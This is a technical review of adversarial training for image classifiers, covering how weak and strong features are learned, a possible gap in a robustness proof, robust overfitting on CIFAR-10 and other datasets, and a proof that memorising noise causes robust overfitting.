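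where η′ is proportional to the learning rate. The cubes come from two places. A strong patch produces a response of αA, at which the slope of h is proportional to (αA)². The gradient then adds a multiple of the patch itself to the filter, which contributes another factor of α.

With the simulation's settings, the sums are 2³ = 8 for the strong feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the weak one. Because each coefficient grows in proportion to its square, the one that grows faster soon becomes much larger than the other. If A and B start equal and the steps are small, A has only slightly more than doubled by the time B becomes large. (This and the other growth figures below are calculated from Li and Li's formula.) The model then classifies the training examples confidently using the weak feature, so the loss gradient shrinks and A grows little after that. In the theorem, B ends at around log d, while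 A stays within logarithmic factors of its starting size of about 1/√d.

The outcome depends on the number of weak patches. With five instead of fifteen, the strong feature would outweigh them 8 to 5, and standard training would probably learn it first. If a strong feature were five times as strong as a weak one, it would take more than 125 weak patches to outweigh each strong patch. An image cut into 256 patches could then contain at most two strong patches and still have enough weak ones to outweigh them.

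### How the attack changes the outcome

Li and Li's attacker takes one gradient step to lower the true class's score. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this attack keeps the size of the gradient. It multiplies the gradient by a large step size s and then limits the change in each coordinate to ε. The perturbation is therefore tiny while the weights are tiny. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the growth equations become

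A ← A + η′ · A² · Σ_strong α³ (1 − min{ε/α, s · ΣA³})³

B ← B + η′ · B² · Σ_weak β³ (1 − min{ε/β, s · ΣB³})³

where ΣA³ and ΣB³ run over the filters of the class. The "min" term is the fraction of the feature that the attack removes.

At first the attack removes almost nothing, so training proceeds as before and B grows faster. This phase ends when B is large enough for the attack to erase the weak feature. In the simulation, s = 1,000, so this happens early. If one filter dominates, B needs to reach only about 0.1, because 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1.

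In the second phase, a full perturbation lowers each weak patch from 1 to −0.2. The activation h is flat below zero, so the weak feature's growth term is 0 and it stops growing. A strong patch falls from 2 to 0.8, so the strong feature keeps growing, with a growth term of (2 − 1.2)³ = 0.512. The table gives both terms for other radii, also assuming a full perturbation.

| Perturbation radius ε | Strong feature, (2 − ε)³ | Weak feature, 15 × (1 − ε)³ |
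|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 5.83 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | 1.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.512 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.001 | 0 |

The theorem applies only when ε exceeds β, but by this formula the strong feature already grows faster at ε = 0.5. A larger radius isn't always better for training, since the strong feature barely grows at ε = 1.9.

Li and Li describe adversarial training as strengthening the learning of robust features, which is true of the final weights. Under full attack, however, the strong feature grows about sixteen times more slowly than in standard training, at a rate of 0.512 instead of 8. It still ends up larger because the weak feature can no longer reduce the loss on perturbed examples, so the loss gradient stays large and the strong feature keeps growing.

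The simulation used two classes, patches of 100 numbers, 100 training examples and 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Under standard training, the weak feature dominated throughout. Under adversarial training, the network first reached perfect clean test accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, the weak feature's growth slowed, and the strong feature and robust accuracy began to rise.

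The delay is probably partly due to the form of the attack. A sign-based step would move coordinates by the full ε from the first iteration, giving the weak feature little or no head start.

### A gap in the robustness proof

Theorem 4.4 states that robustness holds for every perturbation within ε, but its proof seems to omit attacks that add another class's strong feature to every patch. The proof accounts for attacks that weaken the true class's strong feature, but its bound on the wrong class's score does not include the effect of adding that class's feature.

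Suppose a network in the simulation's setting uses only strong features, with equal weights for both classes. The attacker reduces the true feature from 2 to 0.8 in its single patch, then adds 1.2 of the wrong class's strong feature to all sixteen patches. Once responses are on the linear part of h, the true class's score is proportional to about 0.8 and the wrong class's to about 19.2, so the network chooses the wrong class by a wide margin.

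Changing the parameter values doesn't help. The network can withstand this attack only if the strong patches' total strength exceeds ε times the number of patches. But the model must also have enough weak patches for their β³ terms to outweigh the strong patches' α³ terms, and both conditions can't hold when ε is greater than β. In the appendix, Li and Li hold the number of patches constant and assume α is far larger than ε. That would stop the attack, but the weak features would no longer dominate standard training.

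Another problem with the simulation is that its two classes are not well separated. Their strong features are only 2 apart in the max norm, which is less than 2ε = 2.4, so no classifier can have a robust test error much below 50%. If the simulation's PGD attack gave a lower error, it missed some perturbations.

The growth equations don't rely on this step of the proof, so they still give a good account of why adversarial training moves the weights from weak features to strong ones. The resulting network also resists the attack that defeats standard training, since that attack only swaps weak features. Its robustness to all perturbations within ε remains unproven.

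Three other simplifications matter:

- **Depth.** The network has two layers, and the second simply adds up responses. Li and Li list deeper networks as future work.
- **Attack.** Training uses a single gradient step that lowers only the true class's score. Li and Li leave the extension to PGD open. An attack that also raised wrong classes' scores would insert their features during training, which might change what the network learns.
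- **Feature directions.** Each feature occupies one coordinate, which makes it hard to erase in the max norm. If a feature of strength 2 were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, each would hold only 0.2, and an attacker with ε = 0.2 could remove it completely. Features that overlap are also outside the model, as are inputs that combine many features in one patch.

### Measuring feature learning in real networks

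Li and Li also looked for the predicted shift in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With artificial data, they could delete one kind of feature and measure accuracy on what remained, which they call feature learning accuracy. The features in real images aren't labelled, so they used the reconstruction method of Ilyas and colleagues. They produced "non-robust" images by matching the hidden responses of a standard reference network, and "robust" images by matching those of an adversarially trained one. Then they measured how well other networks classified each set. The perturbation radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

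| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on "non-robust" images | Accuracy on "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
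| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

The pattern matches the theory, but the measure is partly circular because it defines non-robust features as whatever a standard network responds to. A second standard network will probably respond to similar things, whether or not they are weak, common or easy to erase. The same applies to the robust images and adversarially trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by training new networks on the rebuilt images and attacking those networks on ordinary test images, which measures robustness directly.

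The sizes of the changes are more informative, because the definition doesn't fix them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy on the non-robust images by 81 percentage points, to about the level of guessing, but raised accuracy on the robust images by less than 7. The drop was also larger than the rise on the other two datasets. Standard networks classified 45% to 65% of the robust images correctly, so they had learned something from robust features. In the theorem, networks barely learn the strong feature under standard training, but real networks seem to learn both robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training seems mainly to remove the non-robust ones.

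Li and Li ran a second test on CIFAR-10 with targeted attacks. They perturbed an image from one class until a reference network's hidden responses resembled its responses to an image from another class. Then they checked whether a separate network also changed its prediction to that class.

| Network attacked | Reference network | Cat → dog | Dog → cat | Car → plane | Plane → car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
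| Standard | Standard | 71.41% | 80.36% | 54.08% | 76.74% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 11.30% | 9.58% | 1.24% | 2.63% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 9.60% | 15.16% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 19.38% | 26.00% | 2.64% | 1.96% |

The first row is good evidence that separately trained standard networks share fragile features. The second row is harder to interpret because adversarial training makes a network's responses difficult to change within the radius. An attack that works by changing those responses is therefore weak from the start, and its failure against standard networks doesn't show that they ignore robust features.

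### Fragility from averaging clusters

Standard training can also produce fragile networks when no feature is weaker than the others. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) proves that when each class consists of several clusters, gradient methods lead two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that generalise well but are not robust. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) identifies a mechanism for this kind of data, in which gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights an average of cluster centres. A more robust network would detect each cluster separately.

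Averaging is fragile. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half in each class, whose centres all have length R and point in orthogonal directions. Averaging combines all the positive centres and subtracts all the negative ones. An input at one centre matches only one of the 100 centres in this combination, but an attacker can move the input against all of them at once, so a Euclidean perturbation of 0.1R is enough to reach the decision boundary. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would withstand perturbations of up to about 0.71R, because the nearest centre of the other class is about 1.41R away.

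In this account, the features are strong, but the network becomes fragile because it combines them badly. Li and colleagues argue that more detailed supervision can help the network separate them, and they report signs of averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well as on artificial data. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, and we can't tell which one is responsible from a standard network's failure under attack alone.

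### Why the network doesn't memorise the noise

Every patch in Li and Li's model contains noise, so the network could in principle fit the training set by memorising it. Their appendix proves that this doesn't happen in standard training. At each step, a filter's projection onto the noise of one training example changes by roughly

(η/N) × (slope of h) × (remaining error on that example)

where η is the learning rate. The factor 1/N is there because the gradient averages over all N examples and each noise patch occurs in only one of them. A class feature occurs in every example of its class. With 100 examples and two classes, about 50 examples push a filter towards the feature at each step, while only one pushes it towards any particular noise patch.

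The proof also limits how long this push can last. Added up over training, the average remaining error is at most of order 1/η, ignoring logarithmic factors. Examples of the same class have similar scores, so no single example keeps a large error after the rest have been fitted. Together, these facts limit the noise learned from each example to about 1/N. Since N is a large enough polynomial in d, the projections stay at about 1/√d, the size they had at the random start. (The bound also allows an error of η/√d per step, which has to shrink along with the loss for the total to stay this small.)

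The data model also favours generalisation. Every noise patch also carries a class feature, and the length of the noise vector is at most the strength of a weak feature, so the network can always reduce its loss by learning something that generalises. Li and Li (2025) prove that adversarial training on different data leads to memorisation.

The appendix states the same bound on noise for adversarial training on this model, but describes the proof only as similar. That is plausible, because once a filter has learned some noise, the attack can erase it just as it erases the weak feature. But the attack also slows the growth of the strong feature, so the loss stays high for longer and the filters have more time to pick up noise. The limit on the total remaining error therefore needs its own proof under attack, which the appendix doesn't give.

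## Robust overfitting in trained image networks

In Li and Li's 2024 model, memorising noise brings a network little benefit. Networks trained on photographs, however, often show robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training while robust training error keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this pattern and measured it on four image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

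They trained with ten-step PGD (five steps on ImageNet, a large photograph collection) and attacked the test images with PGD after every epoch. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the smaller ResNet-18 on SVHN and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). For max-norm attacks, the table compares the lowest robust test error in any epoch with the average over the last five epochs.

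| Dataset | Radius ε | Robust test error, lowest | Robust test error, final | Clean test error at the robust low point | Clean test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by 7 to 8 percentage points. Someone who monitored only clean accuracy would therefore have kept training. On ImageNet both errors rose, but those figures are the least reliable because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its final robust error varied by about 9 points between epochs.

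Euclidean attacks produced the same pattern, usually in a milder form. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ radius of 128/255, robust test error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

The failure that Mądry and colleagues saw in one-step training, now called catastrophic overfitting, is different from robust overfitting. PGD defeats a network with catastrophic overfitting even on its training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on test images. When Rice and colleagues chose a step size that avoided catastrophic overfitting, robust test error in one-step training on CIFAR-10 still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

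### The role of the learning rate

Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting the learning rate (the factor that multiplies each gradient step) at 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell abruptly after the first reduction, reached its minimum shortly afterwards, and rose from then on.

Lowering the learning rate gradually didn't prevent robust overfitting, although the timing suggests that the sudden drop causes it. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, including a linear decrease and a cosine curve. Robust test error still turned upwards, and its lowest point was higher than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training began with a learning rate of 0.01, robust overfitting started before the rate had changed. Robust overfitting therefore seems to depend more on a low learning rate than on a reduction during training.

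A lower learning rate can also reduce robust test error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the lowest robust test error was 49.3% when the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.05, 46.7% when it dropped to 0.01, and 46.0% when it dropped to 0.006. The small steps seem to let the network both improve quickly and overfit.

### Early stopping and its competitors

Early stopping means keeping the network from the epoch where it did best on data outside the training set. Choosing that epoch by test error would understate the network's error on new data, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used those to choose. The chosen network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest robust test error.

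Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a leading method at the time, trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs. Its published robust test error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and test attack.

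They also tested standard remedies for overfitting, choosing the best setting for each. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-back images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ₁ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ₂ penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
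| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The penalties, cutout and mixup act throughout training. At weak settings they left the overfitting in place, and at strong settings they stopped the network from fitting the training data well enough. Early stopping avoids this compromise because it does not alter training before robustness peaks. Combining it with one of these four remedies improved on early stopping alone by at most 0.4 points.

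Training with extra images is the exception, with a lowest error 6.5 points below that of early stopping alone. This gain fits the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more data than standard learning. The final error with extra images was high mostly because the error swung widely between epochs, not because it rose steadily.

Larger networks also helped, but didn't eliminate robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet and found that the lowest robust test error kept falling as width increased, but the final error remained well above the lowest at every width. Wider networks have more room to memorise, so their greater robustness at the best epoch counts against the simple explanation that networks overfit because they are too big.

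### Remedies after 2020

Later methods removed most of the decline. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared several of them in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

| Training method | Clean accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, final epoch |
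|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| With label smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| With temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Label smoothing sets the target probability for the labelled class slightly below 1. Self-adaptive training mixes the network's own predictions into the labels. Distillation trains the network on another network's predicted probabilities, and here it also averages the weights from different points in training. In co-teaching, two networks select training examples for each other. Temporal ensembling, proposed by Dong and colleagues, adds a penalty when the network's predictions for an image move away from a running average of its earlier predictions for that image.

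Weight averaging with distillation cut the late decline in robust accuracy from 5.9 points to 0.6 and slightly raised clean accuracy. However, none of these methods raised the best robust accuracy by as much as 3 points, and the attack still succeeded on about half the test images. The gap between training and test robustness was about 50 percentage points in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. The late decline is only a small part of that gap, so a method can eliminate robust overfitting and still leave most of the gap.

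These 2021 results for a small network are not current records. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, observed robust overfitting again when training a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD for 200 epochs. They list smoother objectives, flatter loss surfaces and additional training data among the remedies, and argue that none came with a satisfactory explanation of the mechanism.

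### Training on random labels

If a network memorises its training examples, it should be able to fit labels unrelated to the images. Earlier researchers had found that networks can do this under standard training. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with adversarial training. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a Wide ResNet at ε = 8/255.

PGD training failed to fit the random labels, but TRADES, using the same architecture, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images even under attack. The architecture therefore has enough capacity to memorise random labels robustly, at least against ten-step PGD, so the failure of PGD training must have another cause.

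Dong and colleagues traced it to unstable gradients. Suppose that perturbing an input changes the gradient of the clean loss by at most K times the size of the perturbation. For two nearby settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, they proved that

change in adversarial gradient ≤ change in clean gradient + 2εK

The extra term arises because the worst perturbation can differ between the two settings of the weights. Even a tiny step in the weights can change which perturbation is worst and make the gradient jump. Early in training, TRADES avoids this because its clean loss dominates. For about 25 epochs, its clean training accuracy rose while its robust training accuracy didn't.

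To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues began PGD training with the clean loss and gradually shifted all the weight to the adversarial loss. The network then fitted the random labels, which is convincing evidence that the obstacle was the training path, not the network's size.

The fact that a network can memorise random labels doesn't establish that it memorises when trained on true ones. To connect memorisation with robust overfitting, Dong and colleagues looked at the labels used in ordinary training. A "one-hot" label gives the labelled class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. This may be a bad target for an image that already looks a little like another class and that an attacker has pushed further in that direction. Dong and colleagues argue that networks first fit the easier examples and later memorise the one-hot labels of the hard ones, which reduces robustness on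 new images.

Dong and colleagues offer two observations in support. First, robust overfitting didn't occur at small perturbation radii, where a confident label should still be appropriate for a perturbed image. Second, the same examples were hard for two networks trained from different random seeds. When all training images were ranked by adversarial loss in each network, the Kendall rank correlation was 0.85, which means that about 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings, ignoring ties.

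The first observation would also be expected if robust overfitting came from some other difficulty that grows with the radius. The second shows that difficulty is largely a property of the data, but not that fitting difficult examples causes the decline. Temporal ensembling provides stronger evidence because it changes how confidently the network fits hard examples, and it reduced the late drop in robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 7.7 points to 1.0. But its penalty on sudden changes in predictions could help for reasons unrelated to one-hot labels.

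### Labels that adversarial training leaves unfitted

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that adversarial training avoids memorising some mislabelled examples that standard training fits.

Their theory explains why this should help. If the inputs lie in a number of small balls of radius ρ, each containing only one class, then a large enough training set will include at least one mislabelled example in every ball. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly must give the wrong answer at that example. Every other point in the ball is within 2ρ of it, so an attacker with radius 2ρ can move any input in the ball to that example. The classifier's clean test error can still be close to zero, because the regions it misclassifies may be tiny.

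With ten equally likely balls and 1% of labels flipped at random, about 5,300 training examples are enough to put a wrong label in every ball with at least 95% probability. When every ball contains one, any classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust test error of 100% at radius 2ρ, regardless of its architecture or training method.

Sanyal and colleagues tested adversarial training on wrong labels by giving random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. A standard network fitted every label. A network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels.

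The network fitted most of the wrong labels, although its errors fell almost entirely on the randomised examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels. About a tenth of these would be correct by chance, which leaves roughly 8,100 wrong labels. Even if all 994 errors were on wrong labels, the network fitted the other 7,100 or so, about 88% of them all.

Sanyal and colleagues also found genuine labelling mistakes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported that adversarially trained networks predicted none of the mistaken labels. This is weaker evidence because they seem to have found the mistakes by inspecting the networks' training errors, which would miss any mislabelled image that the networks had fitted.

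Adversarially trained networks also misclassify some correctly labelled training images. To find out whether these images are unusual, Sanyal and colleagues measured their self-influence, which is how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was in its training set. A high value means that the other training images don't help much, so the network has to memorise the image to get it right. On CIFAR-10, the misclassified training images had higher self-influence than average for their class.

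Ignoring unusual examples can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly matching images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that looked unlike the rest of their class. The standard network classified both images correctly, while the adversarially trained one misclassified both. From the training data alone, a rare kind of cat can be hard to tell from a dog mislabelled as a cat, but only the rare cat is likely to have a counterpart in the test set.

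### How both findings can hold

The two sets of experiments differ mainly in emphasis. Sanyal and colleagues show that adversarial training resists fitting some examples, while Dong and colleagues show that this resistance has limits and depends on the algorithm. When PGD training fails on fully random labels, it shows an extreme form of this resistance. In the MNIST experiment, most labels were correct, which gave the network a stable start, and it then fitted most of the wrong labels too.

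The two groups also mean different things by noisy labels. Sanyal and colleagues randomised labels or looked for human mistakes. Dong and colleagues accept that the dataset's labels are correct and object only to training the network to be fully confident on perturbed copies of hard images. A network could fail to fit a mislabelled image of a dog and still memorise thousands of ambiguous dog images with correct labels.

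Timing may account for much of the remaining difference. In a small experiment on noisy copies of two MNIST digits, Sanyal and colleagues tracked a standard network during training. By iteration 20 it had learned a good decision boundary, hadn't yet fitted the mislabelled examples, and had relatively few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had fitted all the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples. If adversarial training follows a similar order over a longer period, early stopping works because it ends training before the network memorises too many hard examples.

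In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) looked for this change during adversarial training itself. As robust overfitting began, the share of training examples that the network classified with very high confidence jumped. The network became confident on the clean and perturbed versions of an image together. When the researchers ranked the training images by loss, the most confident tenth in clean form overlapped by about 90% with the most confident tenth in perturbed form, even though PGD training had never used the clean versions.

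The jump in confidence and the decline could have coincided by chance, so Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of removing training examples. In standard training, they separated images that the network classified confidently before overfitting from those it classified confidently only afterwards. Removing the late group reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.42 points, while removing the early group increased it to 5.57. The effect is small, but its direction supports the idea that late-fitted examples cause the overfitting. Lin and colleagues report that removing high-confidence examples also reduces robust overfitting in adversarial training.

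When Lin and colleagues removed the late group during standard training, the average loss on those examples rose by only about 0.01. This suggests that a network may retain an example it has memorised even if later training leaves it out.

### The optimiser and the loss surface

Xu and Zhang attribute robust overfitting to how gradient descent moves over the loss surface, the graph of the training loss as a function of the weights. Their explanation does not refer to mislabelled or unusual examples. The important property of the surface is its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a direction of high curvature, a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot.

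Training uses small random batches of examples, so the weights never settle exactly but jitter around a point. Xu and Zhang treat them as a random cloud and apply a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of theorem that limits the average loss on new data for networks drawn from such a cloud. Leaving out several terms, the bound is

robust loss on new data ≤ robust training loss + ½ Σᵢ hᵢvᵢ − c Σᵢ ln vᵢ + …

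Here hᵢ is the curvature in direction i, vᵢ is the variance of the weights in that direction, and c is a positive constant. The first sum grows when the weights vary more in directions of high curvature. The second term penalises a very narrow distribution of the weights.

If the jitter has settled into a steady state, each part of the first sum has an explicit formula:

hᵢvᵢ = η/(1 − κ) · gᵢ / (2 − ηhᵢ/(1 + κ))

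where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the variance of the gradient between batches, and κ is the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over to the next. The steady state requires hᵢ to be less than 2(1 + κ)/η. With their momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Each drop in the learning rate therefore lets training enter regions ten times as steep.

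On this account, the jitter shrinks almost at once after the first learning-rate drop, so the first sum falls by a factor of about ten and robustness on new data improves. Training then moves into steeper regions. On CIFAR-10, Xu and Zhang found that the largest curvatures rose fourfold between epochs 100 and 150 and the gradient variance doubled. Over the same period, the first sum grew again and robust test error rose.

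Under standard training, curvature also rose after the first drop, but both curvature and gradient variance fell close to zero after the second, whereas they stayed high under adversarial training. Xu and Zhang argue that this is unavoidable, because a network can reach a low adversarial loss only where some directions are steep.

They also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs to favour flat regions. It limited curvature and gradient variance late in training and narrowed the gap between training and test robustness. It also left the training loss high, which suggests that it flattens some directions the network needs.

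The account explains the sudden improvement after the first drop better than memorisation does, but it fits the second drop less well. Xu and Zhang's estimate of the first sum falls sharply again at epoch 150, yet they report that robust test accuracy gets worse in this last stage. The bound also depends on strong simplifications, including a locally quadratic loss and a Gaussian cloud of weights, and Xu and Zhang estimate its terms from at most 20 directions. Moreover, a quantity that contributes to an upper bound need not determine the actual error.

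Curvature also matters less in the formula than in Xu and Zhang's explanation. Far below the stability limit, hᵢ almost cancels out of hᵢvᵢ, which then depends mainly on the gradient variance. If curvature rises from an eighth of the limit to half of it, hᵢvᵢ grows by only 75%, whereas doubling the gradient variance always doubles it. Gradients could vary more between batches because the network is fitting the peculiarities of individual examples, so memorisation might be one cause of the changes that Xu and Zhang measure.

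### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most existing results fit both explanations. Robust overfitting is absent at small radii, which could be because labels are less misleading there or because the loss surface is less steep. Early stopping prevents late memorisation and also keeps the network out of the steepest regions. Adversarial weight perturbation flattens the loss surface, but its high training loss means the network has also fitted its examples less closely.

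Dong and colleagues partly tested measures based on the loss surface by comparing four complexity measures across networks trained on true and random labels. Three, including curvature with respect to the input, could be lower for a network trained on random labels, even when its gap between training and test robustness was larger. Flatness with respect to the weights was more reliable. This supports Xu and Zhang's choice of what to measure, but a steep surface could still be a symptom of memorisation.

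A better experiment would keep the learning-rate schedule fixed and remove the hard examples that a network fits only after the first learning-rate drop. A control run would remove the same number of easy examples. If robust test error stopped rising while curvature and gradient variance still rose as before, the data would be the more likely cause. The optimiser would be the more likely cause if robust test error rose just as much as it did with the hard examples included.

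The reverse experiment would compare networks that fit the same examples with equal confidence but differ in curvature. If the flatter networks were consistently more robust on new images, memorisation alone couldn't explain the difference. The networks would have to be matched on each example, because two networks can have the same average training loss but fit different examples.

Such experiments are hard to run on photographs because nobody can cleanly separate a photograph's features from its noise. Li and Li (2025) instead use artificial data and derive that memorising noise leads to robust overfitting.

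## One signal patch among noise patches: a proof of memorisation

Li and Li (2025) prove that adversarial training can produce a network with low clean test error and low robust training error but high robust test error. In their model, the network learns the class feature well enough to classify clean inputs. It then classifies the perturbed training examples by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new inputs.

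### The data, the loss and the attack

The data follow the two-patch model of Cao and colleagues, except that an input can have several noise patches alongside its signal patch αyu. The signal-to-noise ratio α/(σ√d) grows with d, so in high dimension the signal patch has a much larger norm than a noise patch.

The network applies each filter w_r to every patch, raises the responses to a power and adds them up. Li and Li write out the proof for cubes, where, up to a constant factor, the output is

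f(X) = Σ_r Σ_p ⟨w_r, x_p⟩³

The margin on training example i is then α³U + Vᵢ. As before, U measures how much of the feature the network has learned, and Vᵢ measures how much of the example's noise it has learned.

The training loss is a weighted average of two logistic losses:

(1 − λ) · loss on the clean example + λ · loss on the perturbed example

The weight λ must be below 1, which excludes the objective of Mądry and colleagues, where λ = 1.

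During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along u. The best such attack shrinks the signal from α to α − ε, so the margin becomes (α − ε)³U + Vᵢ. Li and Li set the radius very close to the signal strength:

ε = α · (1 − 1/(√d · polylog d))

where polylog d is a power of log d. Ignoring that factor, the attack leaves 10% of the signal when d = 100 and 1% when d = 10,000.

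If α = 10 and ε = 9.9, the attack reduces the signal to 0.1, and its cube falls from 1,000 to 0.001. To fit a perturbed example as well as a clean one using only the signal, the network would need U to be a million times larger, which means filters 100 times as long.

### Three stages of training

Let A be a filter's projection onto u, and let ρᵢ be its projection onto a noise patch of example i, multiplied by the label. The remaining error is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Write eᵢ for this error on the clean example and eᵢ′ for the error on the perturbed one. Leaving out the small overlaps between different noise patches, one gradient step gives

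A ← A + 3η · A² · average over i of [ (1 − λ) α³ eᵢ + λ (α − ε)³ eᵢ′ ]

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + 3η · ρᵢ² · (σ²d/N) · [ (1 − λ) eᵢ + λ eᵢ′ ]

where η is the learning rate.

**The network learns the signal.** At first, all the errors are about one half. Every clean example increases A, with a factor of α³, while only example i increases ρᵢ, with a factor of 1/N. After about 1/(ηα³σ₀) steps, where σ₀ is the typical size of the initial weights, A reaches about 1/α and the signal's contribution to the clean margin, α³U, is about 1. If λ is a constant, learning the noise takes longer by a factor of about N times the cube of the signal-to-noise ratio.

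The signal almost stops growing while the training loss is still high. Suppose α³U has reached 5. The clean loss is then about 0.007, so clean examples barely increase A. The loss on perturbed examples is still 0.69, the same as for a coin toss, but these examples also barely increase A because their error is multiplied by (α − ε)³, which is 0.001 in the example above.

**The network memorises the noise.** The attack doesn't touch the noise patches, so the error on each perturbed example keeps increasing that example's ρᵢ. The growth rate is proportional to ρᵢ², so growth is slow at first and then accelerates. After about N/(ησ₀(σ√d)³) steps, Vᵢ reaches order 1 for every training example, and the network classifies the perturbed examples by their noise. Li and Li prove that from then on the gradient stays large relative to the loss, so after t more steps the training loss is at most about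 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The first stage depends on the clean loss. With λ = 1, the signal's growth factor would be 0.001 from the start, and the network would probably memorise the noise before it learned the signal, so clean test error would be high as well. Ordinary PGD training uses λ = 1 and still gives good clean accuracy on photographs, so this mechanism at this radius can't be the whole explanation for real networks.

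### The theorem and the simulation

Theorem 5.9 states that after a number of steps polynomial in d, with high probability:

1. The network has partly learned the signal, with U of order 1/α³.
2. It has memorised the noise of every training example, with each Vᵢ of order 1.
3. Its clean test error and robust training error tend to zero as d grows.
4. Its robust test error is at least one half, minus a term that tends to zero.

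(These orders of magnitude must leave out logarithmic factors, because the logistic loss can't approach zero while the margins stay bounded.)

The figure of one half comes from comparing the signal with the noise on a new input. A filter whose response to a memorised noise patch is 1 typically has a response of about 1/√d to a new one, which cubing reduces to about d^(−3/2). The signal contributes about 1 to the margin on a clean input, far more than this noise, but on a perturbed input its contribution falls to d^(−3/2) divided by a power of log d, which is less than the noise. The noise is independent of the label, so it favours the wrong class about half the time.

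This also explains why the radius has to be so close to α. If the attack left much more than 1/√d of the signal, the signal could still outweigh the noise on new inputs, even in a network that had memorised its training examples.

The theorem proves that a gap exists between robust training error and robust test error at the end of training. It does not prove that robust test error was lower earlier, so it does not cover the late rise that Rice and colleagues measured.

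Li and Li also ran a simulation with 20 training examples, two patches of 100 numbers, ten filters, α = 10, σ = 1 and λ = 0.9. The signal and noise terms followed the three stages. After 100 steps, the network had 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training set, but on test data its clean accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%.

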